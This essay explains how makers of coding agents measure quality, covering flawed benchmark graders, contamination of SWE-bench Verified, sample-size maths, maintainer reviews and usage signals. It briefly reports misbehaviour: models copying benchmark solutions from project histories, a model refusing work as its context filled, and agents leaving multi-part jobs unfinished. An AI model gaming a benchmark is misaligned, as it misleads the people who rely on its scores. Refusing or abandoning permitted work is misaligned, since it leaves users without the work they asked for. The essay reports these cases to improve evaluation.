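Before running any agent, the maker should run a reference solution, a known answer that should pass every grader. If it fails, the task or the grader is broken. A pass shows only that the grader accepts one correct answer, so it is also worth grading the untouched codebase, which should fail, and a second correct solution written differently, which should pass.

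Faulty graders can distort scores far more than chance. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. In some tasks, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had told agents to reach a certain score but set the grader to require a higher one, so models that stopped at the stated score failed.

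Finding such faults usually means reading transcripts. If a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, Anthropic treats the task as probably broken. Surprisingly good results need the same scrutiny. When Claude Fable 5 set a record on CursorBench, Nate Schmidt, who runs Cursor's evaluations, suspected it might be cheating. His team read its transcripts on the hardest tasks and decided the successes were real, according to Anthropic, which sells the model and published the story to promote it.

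### Replacing tasks

Cursor updates its test suite, CursorBench, every two to three months. Version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing. The next two updates added planning, code review, instruction following and other kinds of work, and version 4.0 added longer tasks. The current version, 4.1, changed the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time.

Scores from different versions of Cursor's test suite are not comparable because the tasks became harder. Composer 2, one of Cursor's own models, scored 61.3% on version 3, while the later Composer 2.5 scored 27.7% on version 4.0. Claude Fable 5's record was 72.9% on an older version, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 60.0% on 4.0.

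Scores changed even with the small update from 4.0 to 4.1. With the same model and effort level, the changes ranged from a loss of 4.9 points (Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort) to a gain of 3.6 (Gemini 4 Argon at high effort), though some of this is probably chance. LLM Reference recorded that Fable 5.2 at maximum effort took 218 steps and cost $32.79 per task on 4.0. On 4.1 it took 295 steps and cost $48.11, and its score rose by only 1.3 points.

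Terminal-Bench uses three-part version numbers to show how a new version affects old results. The first part changes when the agent's tasks or environment change, and everyone has to run the trials again. The second part changes when only the graders are different, so the old trials just need to be graded again. The third part changes for edits such as corrected documentation, which leave the results valid. By this rule, CursorBench 4.1 should have been 5.0, because it altered tasks and the time limit.

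Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two had become too easy, since all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. The others had public solutions, made models refuse, or had faults that nobody could resolve. Repairing tasks can change scores as much as using a new model. An earlier update changed 28 tasks, according to Terminal-Bench (2026), and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1 points higher as a result.

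A maker need not throw away its easy tasks as a public benchmark does, since they can still serve as regression tests.

### Reading CursorBench scores

Cursor's leaderboard lists each model several times, once per effort level, with the average cost and number of steps. These are some of the entries for version 4.1 at the start of December 2026:

| Model | Effort level | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
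|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 73 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | extra high | 61.4% | $8.09 | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low | 53.4% | $4.26 | 34 |
| Grok 4.7 | extra high | 48.6% | $10.19 | 110 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low | 23.9% | $0.28 | 22 |

A score means little without its effort level. Gemini 4 Hydrogen ranks near the top of the list at extra high effort and near the bottom at low effort. Fable 5.2 is steadier, gaining 8 points from low to max effort, but its cost is 11 times higher at max.

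Costs differ much more than scores do. Grok 4.7 and Haiku 5.5 have nearly the same score in the table, yet Grok cost nine times as much. Costs are calculated from the vendors' list prices, so they can change even if the model stays the same.

The leaderboard doesn't give the number of tasks or margins of error, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. The 0.1-point difference between Hydrogen and Fable 5.2 is too small to be meaningful. By comparison, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists margins of about 2 to 3 points beside its scores.

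All the scores come from Cursor's own harness. LLM Reference notes that Cursor credits part of Fable 5.2's result to improvements in Cursor's prompt and harness. A Claude Code user therefore can't assume the model will do as well in Claude Code.

### How many tasks a suite needs

Suppose a maker changes its system prompt and wants to know whether the change lowered the pass rate from 70% to 67%. The number of tasks it needs depends on how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, the risk of a false alarm is set at 5%, and the chance of detecting a real fall, called the power, at 80%. In the formulas, these choices become 1.96 and 0.84, values from the normal distribution.

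If each version runs on its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. With 0.70 and 0.67, the bracket is 0.4311 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 3,760. Because the difference is squared, detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks is much cheaper. Some tasks are hard and others easy, and this variation cancels out when each task serves as its own comparison. Only tasks on which the versions get different results matter. If d is the share of such tasks and δ is the fall in the pass rate, then

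n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.03, this gives about 860 tasks.

Suppose the old version passes 602 of 860 tasks and the new one passes 576. Treated as two separate samples, these results are unconvincing, because chance would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time. But suppose the maker compares them task by task and finds that 56 tasks passed only with the old version and 30 only with the new. A fair coin tossed 86 times gives a split that uneven less than 1% of the time, so the same runs are now good evidence of a regression.

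The 10% figure is an assumption and may be too low. Even two runs of the same agent disagree on some tasks. In Liu and Han's study, a rerun changed 13% of results on hard tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on 500 tasks often had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. That implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22% of tasks, and the maker would then need nearly 2,000 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the required number of tasks before an experiment, because a rise from 31% to 33% in a single run could easily be luck.

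Few makers have 2,000 good tasks, but they can repeat the ones they have. If the 10% of results that differ do so only because of chance variation between runs, running 100 tasks nine times each detects a 3-point fall about as well as running 860 tasks once. But the conclusion would hold only for those 100 tasks. With a new prompt, the agent could do just as well on them and still become much worse at a kind of work the suite doesn't include.

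The formulas also give the smallest fall a maker can detect with a suite of a given size. With 500 tasks, one trial each and d at 10%, it is about 4 points at 80% power. With separate sets of 500 tasks, it is about 8 points.

### Behavioural tests

An agent can solve every task and still annoy its users. Wu told Willison that people dislike it when Claude Code says it is time to sleep. A test that checks only the final code does not detect this habit. If the agent stops after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue, such a test records the same failure as if the agent had been unable to do the other three.

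The Claude Code team ranks such complaints by importance and writes a test for each in that order. A test for the unfinished job could give the agent a task with five independent parts and count how many it completes before handing control back. The remark about sleep probably needs a different set-up. If it appears mainly in long sessions, a fresh ten-minute task might never provoke it, so a trial has to start from a long saved conversation.

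Cursor has five groups of behavioural tests:

- how the agent handles ambiguous requests;
- whether it follows instructions from the system prompt, the user, rules and skills;
- whether it leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question;
- the quality of its code and comments;
- how it copes when the user interrupts or corrects it halfway through.

For each group, Cursor chose situations that bring out the behaviour and wrote a checklist for judging it. Cursor also trains its own models, so it can address some habits during training. For example, it penalised the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

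Every behavioural test needs a counterpart in which the opposite behaviour is right. Anthropic learned this from web search in its chatbot. A test that only rewards searching produces a model that searches for nearly everything, so the team included questions that the model should answer from memory. An agent that never stops to ask will do very well on the five-part job, so the suite should also contain a job whose third part would delete customer data, where the agent should stop and ask.

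Rare habits take many trials to rule out. If a habit appears in a fraction r of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/r. A maker that runs 300 trials and sees no remark about bedtime can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% of such sessions contain one, though with a million sessions a day, 1% would still be 10,000 sessions.

### One prompt per model, and ablation

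Claude Code has a separate system prompt for each model, which requires more testing because a result for one prompt and model is weak evidence about another pair. A developer with six models and six prompts has to keep six sets of results, and if it adds a rule to all the prompts, it has to test that rule six times.

Engineers use ablation to find out which parts of a prompt a model needs. They remove one line, rerun the suite, compare the results with those of the full prompt, and restore the line before removing the next. A drop in the score means the line was helping, and a rise means it was doing harm. In April 2026, ablation at Anthropic revealed a 3% drop.

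The method is expensive. For a prompt of 40 lines and a suite of 860 tasks, it takes 41 runs of the suite, or about 35,000 trials. At the $0.42 per trial that Liu and Han paid, that comes to about $15,000 for one model.

At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 lines would seem to matter by chance even if none did. A stricter threshold that accounts for all 40 comparisons requires about twice as many tasks. Retesting only the lines that seemed to matter, using fresh trials, usually costs less.

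Removing lines one at a time can also hide an effect. If two lines both tell the agent to keep its answers short, removing either one alone changes nothing, and an engineer might conclude that both are useless and delete them. Testing the removal of related lines as a group avoids this mistake.

Ablation is also limited by what the suite tests. A line that tells the agent not to push code to a shared server without permission will look useless if no task gives the agent a chance to do so. Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic doesn't rely on test scores alone, and a designated owner must approve every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

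### Whether a good agent needs formal tests

Some successful products, including Claude Code, did without all this for a long time. The coding agent Bolt already had many users when its team started writing tests. Anthropic's guide acknowledges that manual checks, staff use and intuition can take a young product surprisingly far.

Some design decisions are also hard to test. Shihipar, who introduced the tool that Claude Code uses to ask the user questions, told Willison that its value is partly a matter of user preference and that designing tools is "more of an art". Wu largely agreed. Staff use can also be quite systematic. The Claude Code team gives new features to colleagues first and releases only those that enough of them keep using. No suite of coding tasks would have predicted the demand for remote control, which lets people steer a session on their computer from a phone. Wu saw little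 need for it until it turned out that many people were steering sessions from the couch every night.

Bad tests can be worse than none. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests consisted of single attempts at short problems and didn't show the model's progress on longer ones.

Anthropic replies in its guide that intuition stops working as a product grows, because a team without tests can't check users' complaints or tell whether a fix has broken something else. It adds that such a team needs weeks to try out a new model, while a team with good tests can switch in days. Anthropic benefits when customers adopt its new models quickly, but its point about regressions holds regardless.

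An engineer who gives an agent 20 jobs a day will see an average of six failures a day at a pass rate of 70% and 6.6 at 67%, a difference nobody would notice. By the first formula above, telling the two rates apart takes about 3,760 jobs on each version, or 188 working days before the change and another 188 after it. A thousand colleagues could get through that many jobs in a morning, but somebody would have to record which ones succeeded, which is already a formal measurement.

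Intuition is good enough for detecting large effects and useful for questions of taste, but it cannot catch a series of small losses in a mature agent. Ten changes that each lowered the pass rate by half a point would take it from 70% to 65%, and the staff would never have seen a clear difference between one version and the next.

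## Whether test scores predict usefulness in real work

A precise score helps an agent's developer only if agents that score higher are also more useful in real work. They may not be if the model has already seen the answers, the grader rejects correct work or accepts bad work, or the tasks differ from what people ask for. Most of the evidence comes from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-Bench Pro, which both take their tasks from the history of real projects.

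### Answers the model has seen

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen an older benchmark for faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, meaning that the tasks and their solutions were in models' training data.

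OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. That task's hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked the most serious cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone.

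OpenAI published examples of tasks that models had memorized, but not how many each model had memorized, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. The effect probably also differs between models, which makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

Agents can also look answers up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Deleting the later history prevents this, but there is no similar fix for answers a model has memorised.

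### Correct work that fails the tests

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that some of its tests were flawed. The company selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

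In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that the description leaves open. For example, the tests for one task import a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a solution that gives the same function another name fails with an error. In 26 others, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. One such task comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The tests check for all three fixes, although the description covers only one of the bugs.

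A model that solved every task except these 82 would pass 418, or 83.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 422 in Liu and Han's runs, so it must have passed at least four of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them; the score would be the same either way.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, which lies between the two results.

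Models can still pass some of the broken tasks. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests missed part of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The top score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the entire set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

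### Passing work that maintainers would reject

Tests can also be too lenient, because they check what code does and not whether anyone would want to keep it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that all of them needed more work before they could be merged into the projects' code.

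Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample is tiny. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had documentation and formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a task.

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. This time, four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

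METR also showed the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and they approved only 68%. To account for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% approval becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

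Some rejected patches were only untidy, but some broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the extra patches were too poorly written to merge, and the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose.

The one-half figure applies to first attempts by models released up to late 2025. A human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

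The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that failed the benchmark's tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests rejected valid work on only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most common. With only 27 tasks reviewed, the true share of tasks where tests reject valid work could also be as high as 19%. For the models METR studied, a failed test nearly always meant bad work, but a passed test was much weaker evidence of good work. As models improve and solve the tasks with sound tests, tasks with faulty tests make up more of the remaining failures.

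FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark with the "blocker" rule, is designed to grade what maintainers care about. It also gives the agent the project's testing and style guidelines, which a human contributor would have.

### Tasks that differ from users' requests

A benchmark with perfect graders and secret answers could still test the wrong kind of work. Berndt and Ralph (2026) examined nine benchmarks in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* and found that they commonly use only a few metrics to measure something as broad as coding capability.

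SWE-bench consists mostly of isolated bug fixes. *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain* (Heloir Yan, 2026) reports that the fix changes only one or two lines in 161 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Terminal-Bench is more varied, but Cursor objects that many of its tasks are abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves. Skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites research by Shibaev and colleagues in which optimising for one coding benchmark brought limited gains on others.

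### SWE-bench and CursorBench compared

Cursor says that public scores often correlate "only loosely" with how useful a model is. Its example is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model that scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%.

In its report on Composer 2, Cursor gives the scores of ten models on CursorBench and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has tasks in several programming languages. These are the six that did best on the public benchmark, all run in Cursor's harness:

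| Model | SWE-bench Multilingual | CursorBench 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 48.4% |
| Composer 2 | 73.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 56.5% |

The top five models score within about 3 points of each other on the public benchmark but are more than 15 points apart on CursorBench. Opus 4.5 scores 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.2 on one benchmark and 8.1 points lower on the other.

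The two rankings agree more than Cursor's wording suggests. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, 38 are in the same order on both benchmarks. Five of the seven exceptions involve one of Cursor's own Composer models, and in all five the Composer model does better on CursorBench. Among the seven models from other companies, 19 of 21 pairs are in the same order.

The Composer pattern has two plausible explanations. Cursor trains these models for the work its users do, and CursorBench may measure that work better. Or the models may have adapted to Cursor's harness and to the kind of request its engineers write, which would help less elsewhere. The later Composer 2.5 fits the same pattern. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model came third on several independent benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but led on CursorBench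 when every model used its default settings.

Evidence from live use could help decide between these explanations. Heloir Yan describes a chart published by Cursor in which CursorBench's rankings follow Cursor's live measures of quality more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. This is the right kind of check, and few other makers could run it because it requires both a benchmark and many users. The live measures come from people using Cursor, so they can't show whether CursorBench predicts what happens in another company's agent. Anthropic also reports that Cursor built the benchmark because public scores no longer matched developers' reactions, so some agreement with live data is to be expected. Correct predictions for new models would be more convincing.

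### Ratings from OpenHands users

For *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), the developers of OpenHands and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 people doing their own work. Whenever the agent stopped, the interface showed a prompt to rate it from one to five stars. The median user sent ten messages in a session, whereas most benchmarks give the agent one request and no further help.

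Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, 1,747 in all. To get more out of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent saved its work to the project at the end. They then estimated the average satisfaction with each version of the agent as

estimate = R + λ × (P_unrated − P_rated)

where R is the average of the real ratings, and P_unrated and P_rated are the average predictions for sessions without and with a rating. If the rated sessions happen to look better than the others, the bracket is negative and lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how well the predictions track real ratings, and with useless predictions it falls to zero, leaving the plain average. The method made the margins of error nearly 40% narrower than in an ordinary A/B test. It assumes that rated and unrated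 sessions are alike, which was roughly true except that people who gave ratings had sent more messages.

Stronger models raised user satisfaction by 6 to 8%, while changes to the agent's planning and memory made less than a 3% difference. But a better benchmark score did not always mean more satisfied users. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet when Chen and colleagues compared ratings for the seven matching kinds of work, users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of them.

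Chen and colleagues call this an anti-correlation, which is too strong a word for a split of four to three. The 1,747 ratings were also divided among three experiments, so each comparison by type of work is based on few ratings. Still, the result shows that a clear lead on benchmarks doesn't always lead to a clear preference among users.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, where programmers propose changes to a project as pull requests. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

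Relative to that group, Fable 5 users had 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests merged within a week when they had access to the model. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the real effect may be zero. Merge rates did not rise after other model upgrades in 2026 either, although the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher.

Whether this counts against the benchmark depends on how well a merge indicates that the code is good. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. An effect of 4.3 points, at the top of the interval, would have meant that more than half of the remaining pull requests were also merged in that time. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Most of Hua's developers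 were accepting their own code, while METR's maintainers were judging strangers' code by a project's standards.

A better model could also help in ways that merge rates miss, such as by saving the developer from rewriting half the code before merging it. Hua found that upgrading to a newer model did not significantly change the number of pull requests merged per week or the share that failed automatic checks. Developers whose new model scored 11 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro therefore had no large, visible gain in finished public work, but they may have had smaller gains or gains in quality.

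### What outsiders can reproduce

Cursor sells both the agent that CursorBench tests and some of the models on its leaderboard. Outsiders can't run the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI takes the CursorBench figures on its website from Cursor's leaderboard. But outsiders can compare Cursor's ranking with those of other benchmarks, as with the ten models above.

Public benchmarks are much easier to check. Anyone can open the task with "get_annotation" and see that OpenAI's criticism is fair. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified on its own machines, using the 484 tasks it could get to work, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The Center for AI Safety tests all models on SWE-Bench Pro with the same set-up, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

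Independent runs matter because a company's reported score can be hard to reproduce. The makers of Kimi K2.5 reported 73.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual, but Cursor measured 65.1% in its own harness. The harness can also change how models rank. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of building user interfaces, GLM-5.3 came second of five models in OpenCode and last in OpenHands.

Outside researchers can check the field studies only in part. Hua's data come from public GitHub pages and are available to other researchers. Chen and colleagues promised to release their code and anonymised features of the sessions, but they can't share users' code, so nobody else can check whether a highly rated session produced good work.

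### Which uses of benchmarks survive

METR, whose studies are among the strongest evidence against taking scores at face value, says that benchmarks are still informative and that people can use them to compare models. The main advantage of benchmarks is that they are cheap to repeat. At Liu and Han's price per trial, a run of 860 tasks costs about $360. For its review of 296 patches, METR had to find maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of coding benchmarks, likewise describes tests as fast and cheap but narrow, and reviewers' comments as slower but able to cover taste and policy.

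Benchmarks are also good at showing large differences. In Cursor's data, whenever two models are more than 8.2 points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual, the higher-scoring one also leads on CursorBench. Heloir Yan similarly says that public benchmarks still separate weaker models from strong ones but can't rank the best few. A maker can therefore use them to rule out weak candidates before paying for more expensive tests.

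Flawed tasks do little harm when a maker compares two versions of its harness with the same model. Both versions fail a task with impossible tests and usually pass one whose answer the model has memorised, so neither kind of task affects a task-by-task comparison. But tests that don't measure code quality won't detect a change in it, however many tasks there are.

Given this criticism, a score of 80% should not be read as the share of users' requests that an agent will handle well. A 2-point lead of one top model over another could come from differences between test machines, memorised answers or faulty tests. An agent's maker would learn more by giving both models to some of its users.

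## Usage data as evidence of quality

Most users never tell an agent's maker how a job went, but their behaviour often indicates it. They delete code they dislike, paste an error message into the chat, or stop using the product. Makers automatically record some of this behaviour and use it to measure quality. The data come from real codebases and from configurations that no core suite includes, but every measure is only an indirect sign of whether the agent did its job.

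### What makers record

The simplest records are times and counts. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends the company data on speed, reliability and usage patterns, but no code or file paths. *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the command-line version of Codex similarly sends OpenAI anonymous figures without code, and that companies can send fuller records of their programmers' sessions to their own servers.

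Cursor can record more, because every request passes through its servers, where it assembles the final prompt. Heule and Katz list response time, token use, the number of tool calls and the cache hit rate, which is how often the model's vendor can reuse text it has already processed. These figures show whether the agent has become slower or more expensive, but not whether it did good work, since extra tool calls could mean that it is checking its changes or that it is stuck. Cursor therefore has two further measures, one based on the code and one on what the user writes next.

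### Keep Rate

Keep Rate is the fraction of agent-written code still in the codebase after a fixed time. Heule and Katz describe the calculation in general terms:

1. Cursor takes a set of changes that the agent proposed.
2. After a fixed time, it checks how much of that code is still in the user's codebase.
3. It divides what remains by what the agent proposed.
4. It repeats the check at later times.

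Suppose an agent writes 200 lines. The user deletes 30 of them that afternoon and has the agent rewrite another 20 the next morning. A check at noon that day finds 150 of the original lines, so the Keep Rate is 75%. Both edits suggest the first answer fell short, but a record of whether the user clicked "accept" would not show either edit.

Cursor has not published the intervals or its method of matching code, and both affect the result. An hour is too short for a user to find a bug that appears only in the weekly payroll run. After three months, much of the code may be gone because the company dropped the feature. If Cursor compares exact text, a hook that reformats every file would make good code look deleted. If it averages over lines, one 1,000-line web page counts as much as 200 five-line bug fixes.

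Keep Rate also misses code the agent should have written but didn't. If the agent completes two parts of a five-part job and the user keeps both, the Keep Rate is 100%. Kept code also counts the same whether the user checked it carefully or never read it. Unread code may be common, since most of the developers Hua followed were accepting their own pull requests.

### The user's next message

Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies to the agent's first answer and judge whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature suggests that the agent did its job, while pasting a stack trace suggests that it didn't. This measure can catch unfinished work that Keep Rate misses, because the user is likely to ask for the rest. It is also available within minutes.

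A user's next message is not always a reliable sign of how well the agent did. The user may start on the next feature before trying the first one, or paste a stack trace from an old bug unrelated to the agent's work. Silence is also ambiguous, because users may stop sending messages when they give up or when they have exactly what they wanted.

Mistakes by the language model also make real changes look smaller. Suppose it recognises 90% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied ones. If the true share of satisfied users is s, the measured share is

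measured = 0.9 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

When true satisfaction falls from 70% to 67%, measured satisfaction falls from 69.0% to 66.9%. Because the measured drop is 2.1 points instead of 3, the maker needs about twice as many sessions to detect it.

The length of a conversation is harder to interpret than its content. In Cursor's June 2026 figures for agents that run on cloud machines, about a third of one-turn conversations produced a pull request, and users merged 67% of those. More than four-fifths of conversations with 12 or more turns produced a pull request, and users merged 59% of those. So about 22% of the short conversations and at least 47% of the long ones led to merged code. A maker that counted every follow-up message as a complaint would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But the figures don't prove that follow-ups improve the code, because many one-turn conversations may have been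 questions that needed no code.

### Tool errors and alerts

A failed tool call is easier to identify than a dissatisfied user because the harness receives an error. The error also stays in the conversation, where it takes up tokens and can lead the model into further mistakes. Heule and Katz call this "context rot".

Cursor sorts these failures into unknown and expected errors. It treats every unknown error as a bug in the harness. Expected errors have familiar causes, which Cursor labels:

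- InvalidArguments and UnexpectedEnvironment cover the model's own mistakes and contradictions in its context, such as an attempt to read a file that doesn't exist.
- ProviderError covers outages at outside services, such as the one behind web search.
- UserAborted means that the user stopped the call.
- Timeout means that the call took too long.

Cursor raises an alert when the rate of unknown errors for any tool passes a fixed threshold. Expected errors need a different rule because some of them are harmless. For example, a search may time out because the search tool has become slow or because the model wrote an inefficient query for a huge codebase. Cursor therefore raises an alert for expected errors when their rate is well above its usual level.

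Each combination of tool and model has its own baseline failure rate, because some models make more mistakes than others with the same tool. Suppose one model fails 1% of its file edits and another fails 4%. If the second model's share of all edits grows from 20% to 50%, the combined failure rate rises from 1.6% to 2.5%, even though neither model's rate has changed. Separate baselines prevent that false alarm, but they can't reveal a fault that has existed since the tool was introduced, because the baseline already includes it.

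Once a week, an automated agent searches Cursor's logs for errors that are new or have recently become more common. It has a skill with instructions for searching the logs. For each problem it investigates, it opens or updates a ticket in the team's backlog, and engineers can then start other agents on the fixes.

During one focused effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors to about a tenth of their previous level. Heule and Katz report that all tools reached at least 99% reliability and many reached 99.9%. The difference matters in long sessions because, if errors are independent, a session with 100 tool calls has a 63% chance of at least one error at 99% reliability and a 10% chance at 99.9%.

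Reliable tools do not guarantee good work, as Heule and Katz acknowledge. If an agent edits the wrong file and the tool returns no error, the call counts as successful. Cursor also found that one model began refusing work as its context filled up, saying the task seemed too big. These refusals cause no tool errors, so the error rate would look normal. Cursor reduced the problem by changing the prompt.

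### Customer retention

Users who leave drop out of all these measures, which can make the averages look better. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users keep 85% of the agent's code and the other 200 keep 45%. The average is 77%. If those 200 stop using the agent, the average rises to 85% even though the agent hasn't improved.

Retention, the share of users who come back, captures this loss. Alexander Embiricos, who leads the Codex product at OpenAI, discussed it in a 2025 podcast interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)*. In an excerpt in skills.sh's *Retention & Engagement*, he calls looking at day-7 retention, the share of new users still using the product a week after starting, "critically important".

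People tend to become power users of Codex, so its developers can easily forget what the first hour is like. Embiricos recommends signing up again from scratch. Podcasts Distilled's *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck (and what's coming in 2026)* (2025), a summary of the interview, notes that the company's staff are a poor substitute for new customers because they know far more about AI than most of the market.

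Retention depends on much besides quality. A programmer whose employer pays only for Codex will keep using it even after a week of terrible results. Someone who installed an agent to build one wedding website may be delighted with it and never use it again. Price changes and rival products also affect retention. When retention falls, an agent's maker can tell that something is wrong but needs other data, such as the tool errors in new users' first sessions, to find out what.

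### From production sessions to new tests at Replit

Replit sells an agent that builds whole applications from plain-language descriptions, often for people who have no code or tests of their own. According to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), Replit's engineers turn customers' sessions into two kinds of tests.

The first kind makes up ViBench, a public benchmark. Each task is a description of an application, drawn from anonymised customer sessions. The agent receives only the description and builds the application from scratch. A second agent tests the result against a written plan, exploring the application step by step because it can't know the layout in advance. Grading against a plan doesn't require a finished answer from the original session, so such a benchmark can include jobs that went badly for the customer, which CursorBench tends to miss. On ViBench, most models do worse when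 they extend applications they built themselves.

The second kind consists of regression tests for faults that Replit discovers in live use. It finds them with a system called Telescope, which works in four steps:

1. It reconstructs each session from the messages, tool calls, errors and other records.
2. It writes a short summary of what went wrong.
3. It converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
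4. It groups summaries that lie close together.

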